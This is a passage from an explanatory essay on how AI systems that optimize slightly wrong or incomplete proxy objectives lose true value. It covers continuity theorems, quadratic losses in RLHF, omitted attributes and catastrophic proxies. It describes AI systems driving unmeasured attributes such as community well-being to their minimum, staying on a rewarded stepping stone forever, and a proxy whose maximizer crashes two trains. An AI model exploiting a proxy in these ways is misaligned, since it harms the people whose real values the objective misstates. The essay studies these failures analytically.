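A local version is easier to apply to proxies. Feinberg and Kasyanov (2014), in *Continuity of Minima*, compare their results with a theorem by Bonnans and Shapiro that uses just one score level. For every objective close to the original, some options must score at least that level, and one compact set must contain all such options for all these objectives. In the example above, the options from 0 to 1 score at least 0.5 under U. Under V, the distant point 1/θ does too, and no bounded set contains 1/θ for every small θ, so the condition fails at that level.

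If the spurious bonus instead levels off at 0.2, any option that scores at least 0.5 must have a true utility of at least 0.3, so x must be below about 2.3. The condition then holds, and the maximizer is x = 0 for every small θ, even though the range of options is unlimited and the uniform error remains 0.2. As with the two-point bound, large errors on bad options do no harm unless they make one of those options look competitive.

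### Options that appear abruptly

The third condition concerns the set of options. Suppose a man with no money can carry up to ten loaves of bread. At any positive price he can take none, but at a price of zero he can take up to ten. His spending constraint, price times loaves ≤ 0, varies continuously with the price, but his set of options expands abruptly when the price reaches zero. If each loaf is worth one point, his best attainable value jumps from 0 to 10.

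The jump matters even more when a proxy shops for him. Suppose the proxy mistakenly believes that he dislikes bread. The mistake does no harm until the options change, and then the outcome is ten points worse for him.

Salas constructs an example in which three constraints limit a pair of numbers, and one of the constraints depends on an angle. For every angle strictly between zero and a right angle, the first number must lie between −1 and 0. At an angle of exactly zero, one constraint stops limiting the first number, which can then be arbitrarily large. The set of options can therefore change abruptly even when each constraint changes smoothly. Salas also proves that the set of options is lower hemicontinuous when the constraints are linear, the parameter only shifts their limits (as a change in income does at fixed prices), and some option always remains available.

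Feinberg and Kasyanov show that the theorem does not need lower hemicontinuity across the whole set. Under their other conditions, the maximizers are upper hemicontinuous exactly when some option close to the old set of best choices remains available after a small change. Poor options can vanish abruptly without affecting the best value. New poor options are also harmless to an agent that maximizes U, but an agent that maximizes V may overrate one of them.

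### Closeness between preferences

All these results measure how close two objectives are by comparing their scores. Economists have also studied what it means for two *preferences* to be close, where a preference is a ranking of options without numbers. *Final Topology for Preference Spaces* (2020) recounts that Gérard Debreu proposed a definition and Werner Hildenbrand generalized it. The definition's key property, according to *Recovering utility* (Chambers, Echenique and Lambert, 2023), is that strict preferences still hold after small changes. If someone strictly prefers x to y, then anyone with similar enough preferences strictly prefers every option close enough to x to every option close enough to y. *Continuity of equilibria in spaces of Bochner and Gel'fand economies* (2026) uses the same property to study whether demand and equilibrium in a whole economy are stable.

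A version of the maximum theorem follows almost immediately. Suppose a sequence of preferences converges to the true one, and their best choices from a fixed set converge to some option x in that set. If the true preference ranked an available option z strictly above x, then preferences late in the sequence would rank z strictly above their own best choices, which is impossible. So x is a best choice under the true preference. This argument doesn't require putting two utility functions on one scale, but because it uses no numbers, it can't be used to measure the size of a loss.

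People may also be unable to rank some pairs of options, in which case no ordinary utility function represents their preferences. *A Maximum Theorem for Incomplete Preferences* (2020) extends the result to such cases. It requires, roughly, that the largest groups of mutually comparable options also converge properly.

Whether a learner's estimates converge to the true preference is a separate question. In *Recovering Preferences from Finite Data*, Chambers, Echenique and Lambert (2019) have an experimenter, Alice, offer Bob a growing number of choices between two alternatives and look for a preference that fits his answers. Fitting the answers isn't enough, because indifference between all alternatives would fit any answers. The paper's main condition rules out such indifference: whenever Bob finds x at least as good as y, he must have a strict preference between some alternative near x and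 some alternative near y. Under this and some technical conditions, Alice's estimates converge to Bob's true preference. The paper also proves a version in which Bob makes mistakes, as long as he is more likely than not to choose the option he prefers.

Recovering the ranking does not automatically recover the utilities. The functions U, U/2, U/3 and so on rank every pair of options the same way, but they converge to a function that is 0 everywhere, which represents complete indifference. Later work by Chambers and colleagues shows that a learner can recover several standard kinds of utility function when the options are monetary payoffs and people always prefer more money, because this provides an objective direction of improvement. Few of the outcomes at stake in the long-run future have such a direction. Alice's questions must also cover all the alternatives that matter. If Bob has never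 faced a choice involving anything like a certain option, his answers alone do not determine where he would rank it.

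## Smooth trade-offs and slightly wrong weights

The 2ε bound allows the loss to be proportional to the error. But if the best option is a smooth compromise between several goods and a proxy gets the balance slightly wrong, the loss shrinks with the square of the error, so a tenth of the error causes about a hundredth of the loss. This is the strongest mathematical support for Grace's suspicion that a little too much weight on satisfaction relative to joy would not be a disaster.

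A budget illustrates the reason. If someone has divided it between joy and satisfaction as well as possible, the last pound spent on each adds the same value, since otherwise moving a pound would help. Moving one pound from joy to satisfaction therefore loses almost no value. Moving the next loses slightly more, because joy is now scarcer and satisfaction more plentiful. The loss from each further pound rises with the number already moved, so the total loss rises with the square of that number.

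### The second-order expansion

Suppose the options are numbers, and the best one, x\*, lies inside the reachable set rather than at its edge. The slope of U is zero there, so for nearby options

U(x) ≈ U(x\*) − ½c(x − x\*)²,

where c is the curvature, which measures how sharply U bends downwards at its peak. Let the proxy be V = U + εh, where h is a fixed smooth function and ε is a small number that scales the error. The loss follows in three steps:

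1. Near x\*, the slope of V is about −c(x − x\*) + εh′(x\*), where h′ is the slope of h.
2. This slope is zero at x̂ ≈ x\* + εh′(x\*)/c, so the choice moves by an amount proportional to ε.
3. Putting x̂ into the formula for U gives a loss of about ½ε²h′(x\*)²/c.

For example, let U(x) = 1 − x² for x between −1 and 1, and let the proxy add 0.01x. The best x moves from 0 to 0.005, and the loss in U is 0.000025. The uniform error is 0.01, so the 2ε bound is 0.02, which is 800 times the actual loss.

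With several quantities to choose, the curvature becomes a matrix. Let H be the matrix of second derivatives of U at x\*, known as the Hessian, and let ∇h be the list of slopes of h there, one for each quantity. If U curves downwards in every direction, the choice moves by about ε(−H)⁻¹∇h, and the loss is about

½ε² ∇hᵀ(−H)⁻¹∇h.

This depends on the slope of the error rather than its size, so a constant error causes no loss. A small error that changes abruptly can be much more harmful. If the proxy underrates the options near 0 by 0.01 and overrates the one at 0.14 by 0.01, the agent chooses 0.14 and loses almost 0.02, the maximum under the 2ε bound. An error that is small everywhere therefore guarantees a quadratic loss only if it also varies gently from one option to the next.

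### The envelope theorem and near-rational behaviour

A closely related result in economics is the envelope theorem, which describes how the best attainable score changes when the objective changes slightly. To first order (ignoring terms in ε²), the score changes as if the agent had kept its old choice, because the benefit of choosing again is only second-order.

If L is the loss in the expansion above, the highest proxy score is about U(x\*) + εh(x\*) + L, while the true utility of the chosen option is about U(x\*) − L. The agent therefore misjudges the value of its choice by about εh(x\*) + 2L, which can be large even when the choice is almost perfect. If its errors at x\* average out to zero, it still overrates its choice by about 2L on average, because it moves towards options that it overrates.

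*Second Order Risk* (Shepard 2009) describes this bias in investment. It simulates a manager who observes two assets for ten periods and buys the one that looks safer. Both have a true risk of 10 percent, measured by the standard deviation of their returns, but the manager's average risk forecast for the chosen asset is 8.7 percent. The choice doesn't increase the manager's actual risk, since the assets are equally risky.

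In 1985, the economists George Akerlof and Janet Yellen used second-order losses to explain how small departures from rationality could have large effects on an economy. A firm that doesn't adjust its price after a shock may lose very little profit, so it has little reason to change it. They called such behaviour near-rational. But if many firms behave this way, output and employment can change by a first-order amount.

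A monopolist with no costs illustrates the difference. If it sells 10 − p units at a price of p, its most profitable price is 5, which earns 25. At a price of 5.5 it earns 24.75, which is 1 percent less. But its sales fall by 10 percent, and its customers' total benefit (the most they would have paid minus what they did pay) falls by 19 percent.

The same caution applies to an AI, because the loss is guaranteed to be second-order only when measured by U, the standard that the proxy approximates. If V slightly misstates one group's values, that group loses little, but x\* is probably not the best option for everyone else, so their gains or losses can be proportional to ε.

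### Which directions matter

Wentworth's toy model of value fragility applies the same expansion to states of the world. Any small change from the best state is a combination of changes in independent directions, each with its own curvature. People might care a lot about the oxygen content of a building's air and very little about the shade of its paint. If an AI can change only the paint, every state it can reach near the best one is nearly as good. If it can also change the air, U is fragile to any error that shifts the oxygen content of the AI's preferred state.

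Errors about the sharply curved directions don't always cause the largest losses. Suppose the curvature of U is 100 for air and 1 for paint. Moving either quantity by 0.1 from its best level loses 0.5 for air and 0.005 for paint. Now suppose the proxy has both curvatures right but adds an error with a slope of 0.1 in each direction. Because U is so steeply curved for air, this error moves air by only 0.001, while it moves paint by 0.1. The losses are then 0.00005 for air and 0.005 for paint.

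A mild extra preference for thinner air therefore does little harm if the proxy accurately represents how badly people need oxygen. But if the proxy has the wrong ideal oxygen level, its steep penalty for deviating from that level will keep the oxygen at the wrong level.

### A budget with slightly wrong weights

Suppose an agent divides a budget among joy, satisfaction and discovery, and the true utility is

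U = a₁ log x₁ + a₂ log x₂ + a₃ log x₃,

where xᵢ is the amount spent on good i, log is the natural logarithm, and the weights aᵢ add up to 1. The logarithm gives each good diminishing returns: doubling the spending on it always adds the same amount of utility, so each further pound adds less.

An extra pound spent on good i adds about aᵢ/xᵢ. At the best division this must be equal for all three goods, so spending on each is proportional to its weight. If the budget is 1, the best choice is xᵢ = aᵢ. A proxy of the same form with weights wᵢ, which also add up to 1, leads to xᵢ = wᵢ instead. The loss is therefore exactly

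Σ aᵢ log aᵢ − Σ aᵢ log wᵢ = Σ aᵢ log(aᵢ/wᵢ).

This quantity is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, a standard measure of how far one probability distribution is from another. It is zero when the weights are equal and positive otherwise.

Suppose the true weights are 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2, and the proxy weights are 0.45, 0.33 and 0.22, so each proxy weight is off by a tenth of the true value. The three terms are 0.0527, −0.0286 and −0.0191, which add up to a loss of about 0.005. The agent would lose the same amount if it divided its budget perfectly but had 0.5 percent less to spend.

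The 2ε bound is useless here. The gap between V and U has no upper limit, because the logarithm falls towards minus infinity as spending on a good approaches zero. The two-point bound, which uses only the errors at the best and chosen divisions, gives about 0.01, twice the actual loss.

The number of goods need not matter either. If every weight is off by about 10 percent, the loss is about 0.005 whether there are three goods or three thousand. So complexity by itself does not make human values fragile, but it matters if each extra component brings an error that does not shrink with the component's importance. Shepard's investors face this problem when they estimate how the returns of many assets vary together. Optimization then aligns the portfolio with the errors in these estimates, and Shepard finds that many small errors compound into a large one. For 500 assets and four years of daily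 returns, his correction doubles the forecast risk.

### Quadratic losses in language-model training

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains a language model to produce responses that people prefer. Developers fit a reward function to people's judgements, then optimize the model's policy (the probabilities it assigns to possible responses) for that reward. They usually subtract from the reward a penalty for moving away from a reference policy, typically the model's policy before this stage. The penalty is 1/η times the KL divergence from the reference policy, so a large η means a weak penalty.

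Without the penalty, expected reward is a weighted average of the responses' rewards, so the best policy always gives the top-scoring response. The penalty adds the curvature needed for the loss to be quadratic in the reward error. Zhao, Ye and colleagues (2024), in *Sharp Analysis for KL-Regularized Contextual Bandits and RLHF*, prove that the loss is at most η times an average of the squared error in the reward. If no reward is off by more than 0.1 and η is 1, the loss is at most 0.01, compared with 0.2 under the 2ε bound. If η is 100, the quadratic bound rises to 1, so the 2ε bound is tighter.

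The quadratic rule also reduces the data needed for training. Once the target loss is small enough, cutting it to a tenth takes roughly ten times as many ratings in the analysis by Zhao and colleagues, compared with a hundred times as many in earlier analyses.

In *Which Pairs to Compare for LLM Post-Training?*, Han, Goyal and Ma (2026) use the idea of important directions to choose which pairs of responses people compare. They show that the loss is approximately quadratic in the errors of the policy's parameters, with a matrix that determines which errors matter most. Their method selects the pairs that best reduce those errors. In simulations with a known reward, it had a substantially lower loss than choosing pairs at random with the same number of labels.

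These theorems treat the penalty as part of the true objective. If people care only about the reward, the penalty is an error in the proxy, and the theorems don't bound the loss it causes.

### Corners, flat peaks and large errors

The quadratic rule fails when the best choice is not a smooth compromise between goods. Suppose utility is linear, Σ aᵢxᵢ, so that every pound spent on a good is worth as much as the first. The agent then spends everything on the good with the highest weight (a corner solution). With proxy weights of 0.45, 0.33 and 0.22, joy still has the highest weight, so the loss is zero. With weights of 0.39, 0.41 and 0.20, the agent spends everything on satisfaction and loses 40 percent of the attainable value. Under logarithmic utility, the same weights would lose the equivalent of only 3 percent of the budget.

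Whether slightly wrong weights are harmless thus depends partly on whether each good has diminishing returns. For someone who thinks the billionth happy life adds as much value as the first, utility is linear in happy lives. If the true utility has diminishing returns, the proxy must have them too. Yudkowsky's mind without boredom lacks them, since it sees no reason to stop repeating its best experience. If true utility is logarithmic, a linear proxy with exactly the right weights spends the entire budget on joy and nothing on the other two goods, which is as bad as any outcome can be by the true utility.

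Corner solutions are normal in reinforcement learning without a penalty. Karwowski, Bai and colleagues (2023) explain in *Goodhart's Law in Reinforcement Learning* that a policy's expected reward is a weighted sum of how often it takes each action in each situation, with later occasions counting for less. The possible combinations of frequencies form a shape with flat faces and sharp corners, so some corner is always optimal. In a small example with two situations and two actions, they train policies on proxies that are progressively further from the true reward. Once the angle between the two rewards passes a critical value, the policy "snaps to a different endpoint".

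The quadratic rule can hold again when losses are averaged over many linear problems. *The Curvature of Regret in Contextual Linear Optimization* (Ziliaskopoulos, Vinel and Smith, 2026) studies choices such as when to charge a battery, given predicted electricity prices. A prediction error of size ε changes the choice only if two corners are within about ε of a tie, which happens in a fraction of cases proportional to ε. Each changed choice loses an amount proportional to ε, so the average loss is proportional to ε². In tests on a triangle, a pentagon and a cube, the fitted exponent was between 1.98 and 2.02, although the fit worsened as the errors grew. For a single decision about the long-run future, the ε² would be an expected loss, combining a small chance of losing an amount proportional to ε with a large chance of losing nothing.

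Even with a linear objective, the loss can grow with the square of the error in the weights if the set of options has a curved edge. *Geometry, Local Minimax Risk, and the Limits of Sample Average Approximation* (2026) shows this for weights estimated from data. Suppose the options form a disc and the agent wants to get as far as possible from the centre in one direction. If its sense of direction is off by 0.1 radians, or about 6 degrees, it picks a slightly different point on the edge and falls only 0.5 percent short of the greatest possible distance in the right direction.

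The formula also fails at flat peaks, where the curvature it divides by is zero. If U(x) = 1 − x⁴ and the proxy adds εx, the choice moves by (ε/4)^(1/3) and the loss is (ε/4)^(4/3). With ε = 0.01, the choice moves by about 0.14 and the loss is about 0.0003, which is still small but more than ten times the loss for 1 − x². The loss also shrinks more slowly than ε² as the proxy improves.

If U has several peaks, the expansion describes only small moves around one of them. Maximizing the proxy may lead to a different peak whose true height is up to 2ε lower, so the loss can again be proportional to ε. The formula also doesn't cover a distant option that V badly overrates, because it uses only the slope of the error at x\*.

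Finally, even with a single smooth peak, the error may be too large for a local expansion. In the budget example, suppose the proxy puts even less weight on joy and divides the rest between satisfaction and discovery in the correct ratio of 3 to 2.

| Proxy weight on joy (true weight 0.5) | Loss by the quadratic formula | Exact loss | Equivalent cut in the budget |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.45 | 0.005 | 0.005 | 0.5% |
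| 0.40 | 0.020 | 0.020 | 2.0% |
| 0.25 | 0.125 | 0.144 | 13.4% |
| 0.05 | 0.405 | 0.830 | 56.4% |

Halving the weight on joy wastes about an eighth of the budget, and the formula's estimate of the loss is still roughly right. Using a tenth of the true weight wastes more than half the budget, and the formula gives less than half the actual loss. As the weight approaches zero, the actual loss grows without limit, while the formula's estimate never exceeds 0.5.

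## Leaving something valued out of the objective

An *omission* is a proxy that gives no weight to something the true utility depends on, as with the mind without boredom in Yudkowsky's essay. By contrast, a proxy that gives joy a tenth of its proper weight still leads an agent to spend something on joy. Grace set omissions apart from smaller errors, but we can also measure the size of an omission with the arithmetic behind the 2ε bound.

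### How far the omitted good can move

Write the true utility as U = V + h, where V is the proxy and h is the value of whatever V omits. Let δ be the highest value of h in the reachable set minus the lowest. As before, x\* is the best reachable outcome and x̂ is the one with the highest proxy score. Then

U(x\*) − U(x̂) = [V(x\*) − V(x̂)] + [h(x\*) − h(x̂)] ≤ δ.

Again, the first bracket is at most zero and the second is at most δ, so the loss is at most δ. If V's valuation of the things it includes is also off by up to ε, the limit rises to δ + 2ε.

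This bound depends on how much of the omitted good's value the agent can gain or lose, not on its total value. Suppose a hotel's heating controller is set to balance warmth against cost and leaves out noise. If noise changes the guests' enjoyment by at most half a point across the available settings, leaving it out reduces their enjoyment, net of cost, by at most half a point. But δ can rise when new options appear, as it did when a table became free at Saffron House.

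If the agent cannot affect the omitted good, δ is zero and so is the loss. In *Consequences of Misaligned AI*, Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell (2021) consider this case as a possible safety measure. They prove that if an AI keeps every omitted attribute at its starting level, and its proxy matches the true utility at that level, then any gain in the proxy is an equal gain in true utility. The loss is zero only compared with other outcomes that leave those attributes unchanged, and a better outcome might require changing them. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell acknowledge that it is hard to make an AI avoid affecting a large and unknown set of attributes.

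In Yudkowsky's boredom example, h is the value of novelty. An AI in control of the long-run future could choose anything from endless variety to one experience repeated forever, so δ is nearly all the value that novelty could contribute. The bound is therefore little reassurance, and the actual loss depends on how much novelty is worth and what the AI does with the resources that novelty would have used.

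### A weight that falls to zero

The budget with logarithmic utility shows how a wrong weight turns into an omission. The true weights on joy, satisfaction and discovery are 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2, and the agent spends in proportion to its proxy weights. Now cut the proxy weight on discovery to w and divide the rest between joy and satisfaction in the correct ratio of 5 to 3. The loss is

0.8 log(0.8/(1 − w)) + 0.2 log(0.2/w).

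As w approaches zero, the second term grows without limit. Each tenfold cut in w adds about 0.46 to it, equivalent to losing another 37 percent of the remaining budget.

This happens because the logarithm makes every good essential: no amount of joy can compensate for having no discovery at all. Other utility functions have diminishing returns without this feature. Suppose that

U = √(0.5x₁) + √(0.3x₂) + √(0.2x₃).

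The best division of the budget is again 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2, and an agent given a proxy of the same form again spends in proportion to the proxy's weights. But leaving something valued out of the proxy now causes only a finite loss.

| Proxy weight on discovery (true weight 0.2) | Equivalent cut in the budget, logarithmic utility | Equivalent cut in the budget, square-root utility |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 4% | 2% |
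| 0.01 | 35% | 13% |
| 0.001 | 59% | 18% |
| 0 | 100% (infinite loss) | 20% |

Under logarithmic utility, lowering the weight on discovery from 0.2 to 0.01 causes a large loss, but lowering it from 0.01 to zero makes the loss infinite. The ratio between the proxy weight and the true weight matters more than the difference between them. Two lists of weights can therefore differ only slightly even though one of them leads to an infinite loss. Under square-root utility, leaving out discovery wastes only the fifth of the budget that should have gone to it.

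If utility is linear, omitting discovery from the objective does no harm, because the best plan already spends the whole budget on joy. Diminishing returns make slightly wrong weights nearly harmless, but they also make the best plan include several goods, and omitting any of these from the objective can remove it from the plan.

In *When Goodharting is optimal* (2019), Stuart Armstrong traces the fear of neglected values to diminishing returns. He imagines a robot that can stand on a left or a right square and doesn't know which one earns a reward. If the left square has a 50.1 percent chance of being the rewarded one, the robot should stay there forever. Even someone who cared only about the right square would have accepted the rule of staying on the likelier square before learning which one it was. But if each further turn on a square is worth slightly less than the last, the robot should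 keep returning to both. Similarly, Armstrong argues, people don't regard a universe with twice as much friendship and no fun as equivalent to an ideal one.

The infinite loss in the table depends on the choice of scale. The product x₁^0.5 · x₂^0.3 · x₃^0.2 ranks every division of the budget the same way as the logarithmic utility. If we measure value by this product, the share of value lost equals the equivalent cut in the budget, so omitting discovery causes a finite loss of 100%.

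*No Easy Eutopia*, a 2025 essay from the research organisation Forethought, suggests that the value of the future might be a product of factors such as happiness, autonomy and diversity. In one of its examples, five factors lie between 0.87 and 0.99 and the sixth is 0.03. The average is 0.78, but the product is only 0.021. On this model, a future full of happy, free clones could fall far short of the ideal because it lacks diversity. If value is a sum instead, that future loses only what diversity would have added. The essay offers the product as a toy model, so it explains how a single omission could ruin the future but doesn't establish that one would.

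### Where the resources go

An agent that optimizes a proxy won't necessarily damage what the proxy leaves out, but it often does. Stuart Russell wrote in *Of myths and moonshine* (2014) that a system whose objective depends on only some variables "will often set the remaining unconstrained variables to extreme values". He compared the result to the story of King Midas, who got exactly what he asked for.

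Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell prove a version of this claim. In their model, the state of the world consists of several attributes, and people prefer more of each. A resource limit prevents all the attributes from being high at once, and each attribute has a lower bound. An AI gradually changes the world to raise a proxy that increases with some attributes and doesn't depend on the others. If the world settles into a final state, every attribute left out of the proxy is at its lower bound.

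The proof is by contradiction. If an omitted attribute were still above its lower bound in the final state, the AI could lower it slightly without affecting the proxy score and use the freed resources to increase an attribute that the proxy includes. This would raise the score, so the state was not final. Shah likewise concludes in the Alignment Newsletter that the AI will take any resources that were supporting the omitted attribute and use them elsewhere.

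This theorem does not show that the final state is bad, and Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell note that it "may not even be suboptimal". In their main example, the final state is clearly suboptimal. A system recommends content to users, and its designers care about the sum of four attributes: advertising revenue, the quality of engagement, the diversity of content and the well-being of the community. The squares of these attributes can sum to at most 100. Revenue is easy to measure, engagement and diversity are costly to measure, and well-being is extremely hard to measure. The designers include only revenue and engagement in the proxy. As the system optimizes the proxy, true utility rises at first, then levels off and falls.

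The best state has all four attributes at 5, for a total of 20. The proxy's best state has revenue and engagement at about 7.1 each, and diversity and well-being at zero, for a total of 14.1. The loss has a limit here because pushing either diversity or well-being below zero would use up the resource instead of freeing it.

Their second theorem describes when there is no such limit. The condition is that, for every level of true utility u, the set of states that satisfy the resource limit and reach at least u is compact, ignoring the lower bounds on the attributes. If it holds, optimizing any proxy that omits an attribute eventually drives true utility below any given level, provided that the omitted attribute's lower bound is low enough. If it fails, there is at least one proxy for which this does not happen.

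In Berge's theorem, the compactness of the reachable set supported the optimistic case. Here the set of good outcomes is compact, so an agent that pushes the world far enough in any direction must leave it. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell show that fairly ordinary assumptions are sufficient. Utility and resource use must each be a sum of separate terms, one for each attribute. As an attribute increases, the utility gained per unit of resource must never rise and must shrink towards zero. Raising an attribute by one unit must always use at least some fixed amount of the resource.

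Sven Neth shows the role of the lower bound with a two-attribute example in *Against Proxy Optimization* (2026). Let x be happiness and y beauty, with U = x + y and a resource limit of 2^x + 2^y ≤ 20. The best state has x and y both at about 3.32, for a total of 6.64. The proxy counts only happiness. Neth sets the lower limit for both attributes at 0, but the same formula gives the result for other lower limits on beauty.

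| Lowest possible beauty (y) | Happiness chosen (x) | True utility | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 3.58 | 6.58 | 0.06 |
| 2 | 4.00 | 6.00 | 0.64 |
| 0 | 4.25 | 4.25 | 2.40 |
| −5 | 4.32 | −0.68 | 7.32 |
| −100 | 4.32 | −95.68 | 102.32 |

The proxy and the resource limit are the same in every row. Between the last two rows, the agent gives up 95 units of beauty to gain about 0.002 units of happiness. In the first row, leaving beauty out of the objective is almost harmless because the agent can hardly reduce it.

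### Neth's conditions for harm

Neth objects that the compactness condition is both too weak and too strong. It is too weak because it implies only that optimization would be disastrous if the lower bounds were low enough, and they might not be. Suppose the world starts with x and y both at 2, so that true utility is 4. If beauty cannot fall below 0, maximizing happiness alone raises true utility to 4.25, which is an improvement, though a smaller one than the agent could have made.

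The condition is too strong because it excludes every utility function with a lowest possible value. Neth makes utility an S-shaped function of the total x + y, 1/(1 + e^−(x+y)), so that it always lies between 0 and 1. The proxy leads to the same state as before, but the good outcomes no longer form a compact set. Neth argues that optimizing a proxy can surely go wrong even if there is a limit to how bad things can get.

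A utility function with a range of 1 cannot produce a loss of 102, but it can produce a loss of nearly 1, so this second objection changes less than it may seem to. On Neth's S-shaped scale, the loss is about 0.013 when the lowest possible beauty is 0, about 0.66 when it is −5, and almost 1 when it is −100, so the lower bound matters as much as before. But as the case of 0 shows, optimizing a proxy can push an attribute to its minimum and still lose only about 1 percent of the range.

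In place of compactness, Neth proposes two conditions:

- *Minimal Balance*: in every feasible state with the highest true utility, at least one omitted attribute is above its lower bound.
- *Actual Balance*: some omitted attribute is above its lower bound in the starting state, and every feasible state with that attribute at its lower bound is worse than the starting state.

Optimizing the proxy eventually pushes all the omitted attributes to their lower bounds. Under Minimal Balance, the final state therefore cannot be the best one, so the loss is positive. Under Actual Balance, the final state is also worse than the starting state.

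With beauty limited to 0 or more, the example meets Minimal Balance wherever the world starts. It meets Actual Balance if x and y both start at 3, since the starting total of 6 is above 4.25, but not if they both start at 2. Neth calls the shortfall from the best state the "ideal proxy loss", which is the loss as defined here, and the shortfall from the starting state the "actual proxy loss". The ideal proxy loss is 2.40 in both cases, while the actual proxy loss is 1.75 if x and y start at 3 and −0.25 if they start at 2.

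Minimal Balance can also fail. Suppose that U = x + 2y, the resource limit is x + y ≤ 5, and the proxy counts only y. A unit of y uses as much of the resource as a unit of x and always adds twice as much to U, so maximizing U puts x at its lower bound, just as maximizing the proxy does. Omitting x from the proxy therefore loses no utility, however low that bound is.

Neth thinks that both conditions are plausible for much of what people value. An academic department that maximizes its number of publications might flood journals with variations of the same paper, and no number of papers would make up for their having almost no significance. A past correlation between number and significance would not prevent this. Neth points out that the theorem about lower bounds also covers a proxy that people adopt because it is correlated with what they want. If the proxy and what they want compete for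 resources, optimizing the proxy can destroy the correlation.

Neth considers it an advantage that neither condition requires a precise utility scale. Minimal Balance depends only on which states are best, and Actual Balance only on how states rank. For the same reason, neither condition determines the size of the loss. If the best plan devotes a millionth of the budget to an omitted good, Minimal Balance holds, but leaving the good out may do almost no harm. An optimist could therefore accept that omissions always do some harm and still deny that they ruin the future. Settling that requires knowing how far the omitted good could fall and how much people would lose if it fell that far.

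### Valuing everything at the wrong rates

Even listing every attribute that people care about would not guarantee a good outcome. Cross and colleagues study *tradeoff proxies*, which, like U, increase whenever any valued attribute increases and the others stay the same. These proxies can differ from U only in how much of one attribute makes up for a loss of another.

An agent that maximizes a tradeoff proxy ends up on the *Pareto frontier*, the set of feasible states from which nobody could raise one attribute without lowering another. Cross and colleagues prove that if the attributes have limited ranges, every point on the frontier is the single best state under some tradeoff proxy, including the point that people like least. In one of their examples, an AI runs a restaurant using a proxy that values both the number of meals served and customer satisfaction. Under some such proxies, it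 sacrifices satisfaction completely to serve as many meals as possible.

The worst point on the frontier is usually still better than many states below it. Cross and colleagues describe an exception, a feasible region shaped like a slanted rhombus. People like the state at its top left corner best and the state at its bottom right corner least, and both corners are on the frontier. A tradeoff proxy can select the bottom right corner, although Cross and colleagues consider such regions unnatural.

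This is consistent with the finding that small errors in the weights cause small losses, because the theorem starts with a bad point and then constructs a proxy that selects it. By the 2ε bound, a proxy that selects a point D worse than the best one must be wrong by at least D/2 somewhere in the reachable set. A proxy can be that wrong and still increase with every attribute, because the increase can be arbitrarily small. For example, a weight of 0.001 on discovery meets the requirement, but under logarithmic utility it wastes 59 percent of the budget. Some tradeoff proxies therefore effectively leave an attribute out. Cross and colleagues also stress that they have proved such proxies exist, not that training is likely to produce them.

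The loss from a given error in the rates depends on the shape of the frontier. Suppose the true utility is U = 2a + b and the proxy is V = a + 2b, which swaps the two weights. If the frontier is the straight line a + b = 1, the agent puts everything into b and gets a true utility of 1 instead of 2. If the frontier is a quarter of a circle with radius 1, the agent chooses a mixture and gets about 1.79 instead of 2.24, a loss of 20 percent. Armstrong notes that, in general, small errors have small effects on a rounded frontier but can move the outcome to one extreme on a flat one. Even then, a jump caused by a very small error reduces U only slightly.

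An error that looks small in a list of rewards can also be large compared with what an agent can achieve. *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* (Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy, 2025) constructs an example with three states: an ordinary state with no reward, a stepping stone where the agent loses 1 point per step, and a goal that gives a large reward, M. The agent must cross the stepping stone to reach the goal. Afterwards it returns to the ordinary state, where it usually has to wait a long time before it can try again.

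Suppose M is 1,000 and the agent can reach the goal about once every 1,000 steps. The best policy then earns about 1 point per step. Now suppose the proxy is correct except that it gives the stepping stone a reward of 50, a twentieth of M. An agent that maximizes the proxy will stay on the stepping stone forever. It collects 50 proxy points per step but loses 1 true point per step, which is the worst average possible.

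The proxy in this example treats a useful means as slightly valuable in itself, though it omits nothing. Marklund and colleagues prove that even a slight confusion of this kind leads to the worst outcome when the goal's reward is large enough and the wait is long enough. The error of 51 is small compared with the goal's reward of 1,000, but very large compared with the range of average rewards the agent can get, which is only −1 to about 1.

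## Objectives that are accurate on average but badly wrong in places

Developers usually judge a learned objective by testing it on a sample of cases and averaging the errors. The 2ε bound instead requires a limit on the uniform error, which may be far larger than the average.

Suppose the outcomes are the numbers from 0 to 1 and the true utility is U(x) = x, so 1 is the best outcome and 0 is the worst. The proxy V equals U from x = 0.001 upwards. Below that, V rises linearly as x falls, reaching 1.01 at x = 0. V is wrong about only 0.1 percent of the outcomes, and its average error is about 0.0005. But V is highest at x = 0, so an agent that maximizes V picks the worst outcome and gets a true utility of 0 instead of 1.

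Both functions are continuous and the reachable set is compact, so the example meets the conditions of Berge's theorem. But the theorem describes what happens as the uniform error shrinks to zero, and here the uniform error is 1.01.

Narrowing the spike to a millionth of the range reduces the average error to about 0.0000005, but the agent still picks 0. Testing is also more likely to miss the narrower spike. A thousand outcomes drawn uniformly at random from the range have a 37 percent chance of missing the original spike and a 99.9 percent chance of missing the narrower one.

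A low average error guarantees that large errors are rare. If the average error is 0.0005, at most 0.5 percent of outcomes can have an error above 0.1. That would be enough if the agent chose outcomes the way the tester draws them, but a maximizer picks the outcome its objective scores highest, even if the tester would rarely draw it.

### Catastrophic proxies that pass strict tests

Cross and colleagues ask how strict a test must be to exclude every catastrophic proxy. A proxy is catastrophic if, under every optimizer, the expected value of U falls to its minimum as optimization grows stronger. In their first model, the world has finitely many states, U and V both lie between 0 and 1, and training guarantees that V differs from U in at most a fraction β of the states.

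If U is below 1 in every state, β must be less than one divided by the number of states, so V must equal U exactly. If even one error were allowed, V could equal 1 in the worst state and U in every other state, and the worst state would then be V's only maximizer.

Their example is an AI that controls two switches at a railway junction as two trains approach.

| Outcome | True utility (U) | Proxy (V) |
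|---|---|---|
| Both trains go straight | 0.9 | 0.9 |
| Only train 2 turns | 0.7 | 0.7 |
| Only train 1 turns | 0.4 | 0.4 |
| Both trains turn and crash | 0.0 | 1.0 |

The proxy scores three of the four states correctly, but maximizing it crashes the trains. Twenty switches have 1,048,576 possible settings, so a proxy could score more than 99.9999 percent of them correctly and still be highest at the worst one.

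The test can be looser if some states are perfect, with U = 1. No score can exceed 1, so raising the score of the worst state only makes it tie with the perfect ones. To be catastrophic under every optimizer, a proxy must also lower the score of every perfect state. If 30 percent of the states are perfect and U takes at least three different values, a β of 30 percent is therefore strict enough. However, an agent might still break a tie in favour of the worst state. The protection also depends on the cap, since a score of 1.01 would rank the worst state above the perfect ones.

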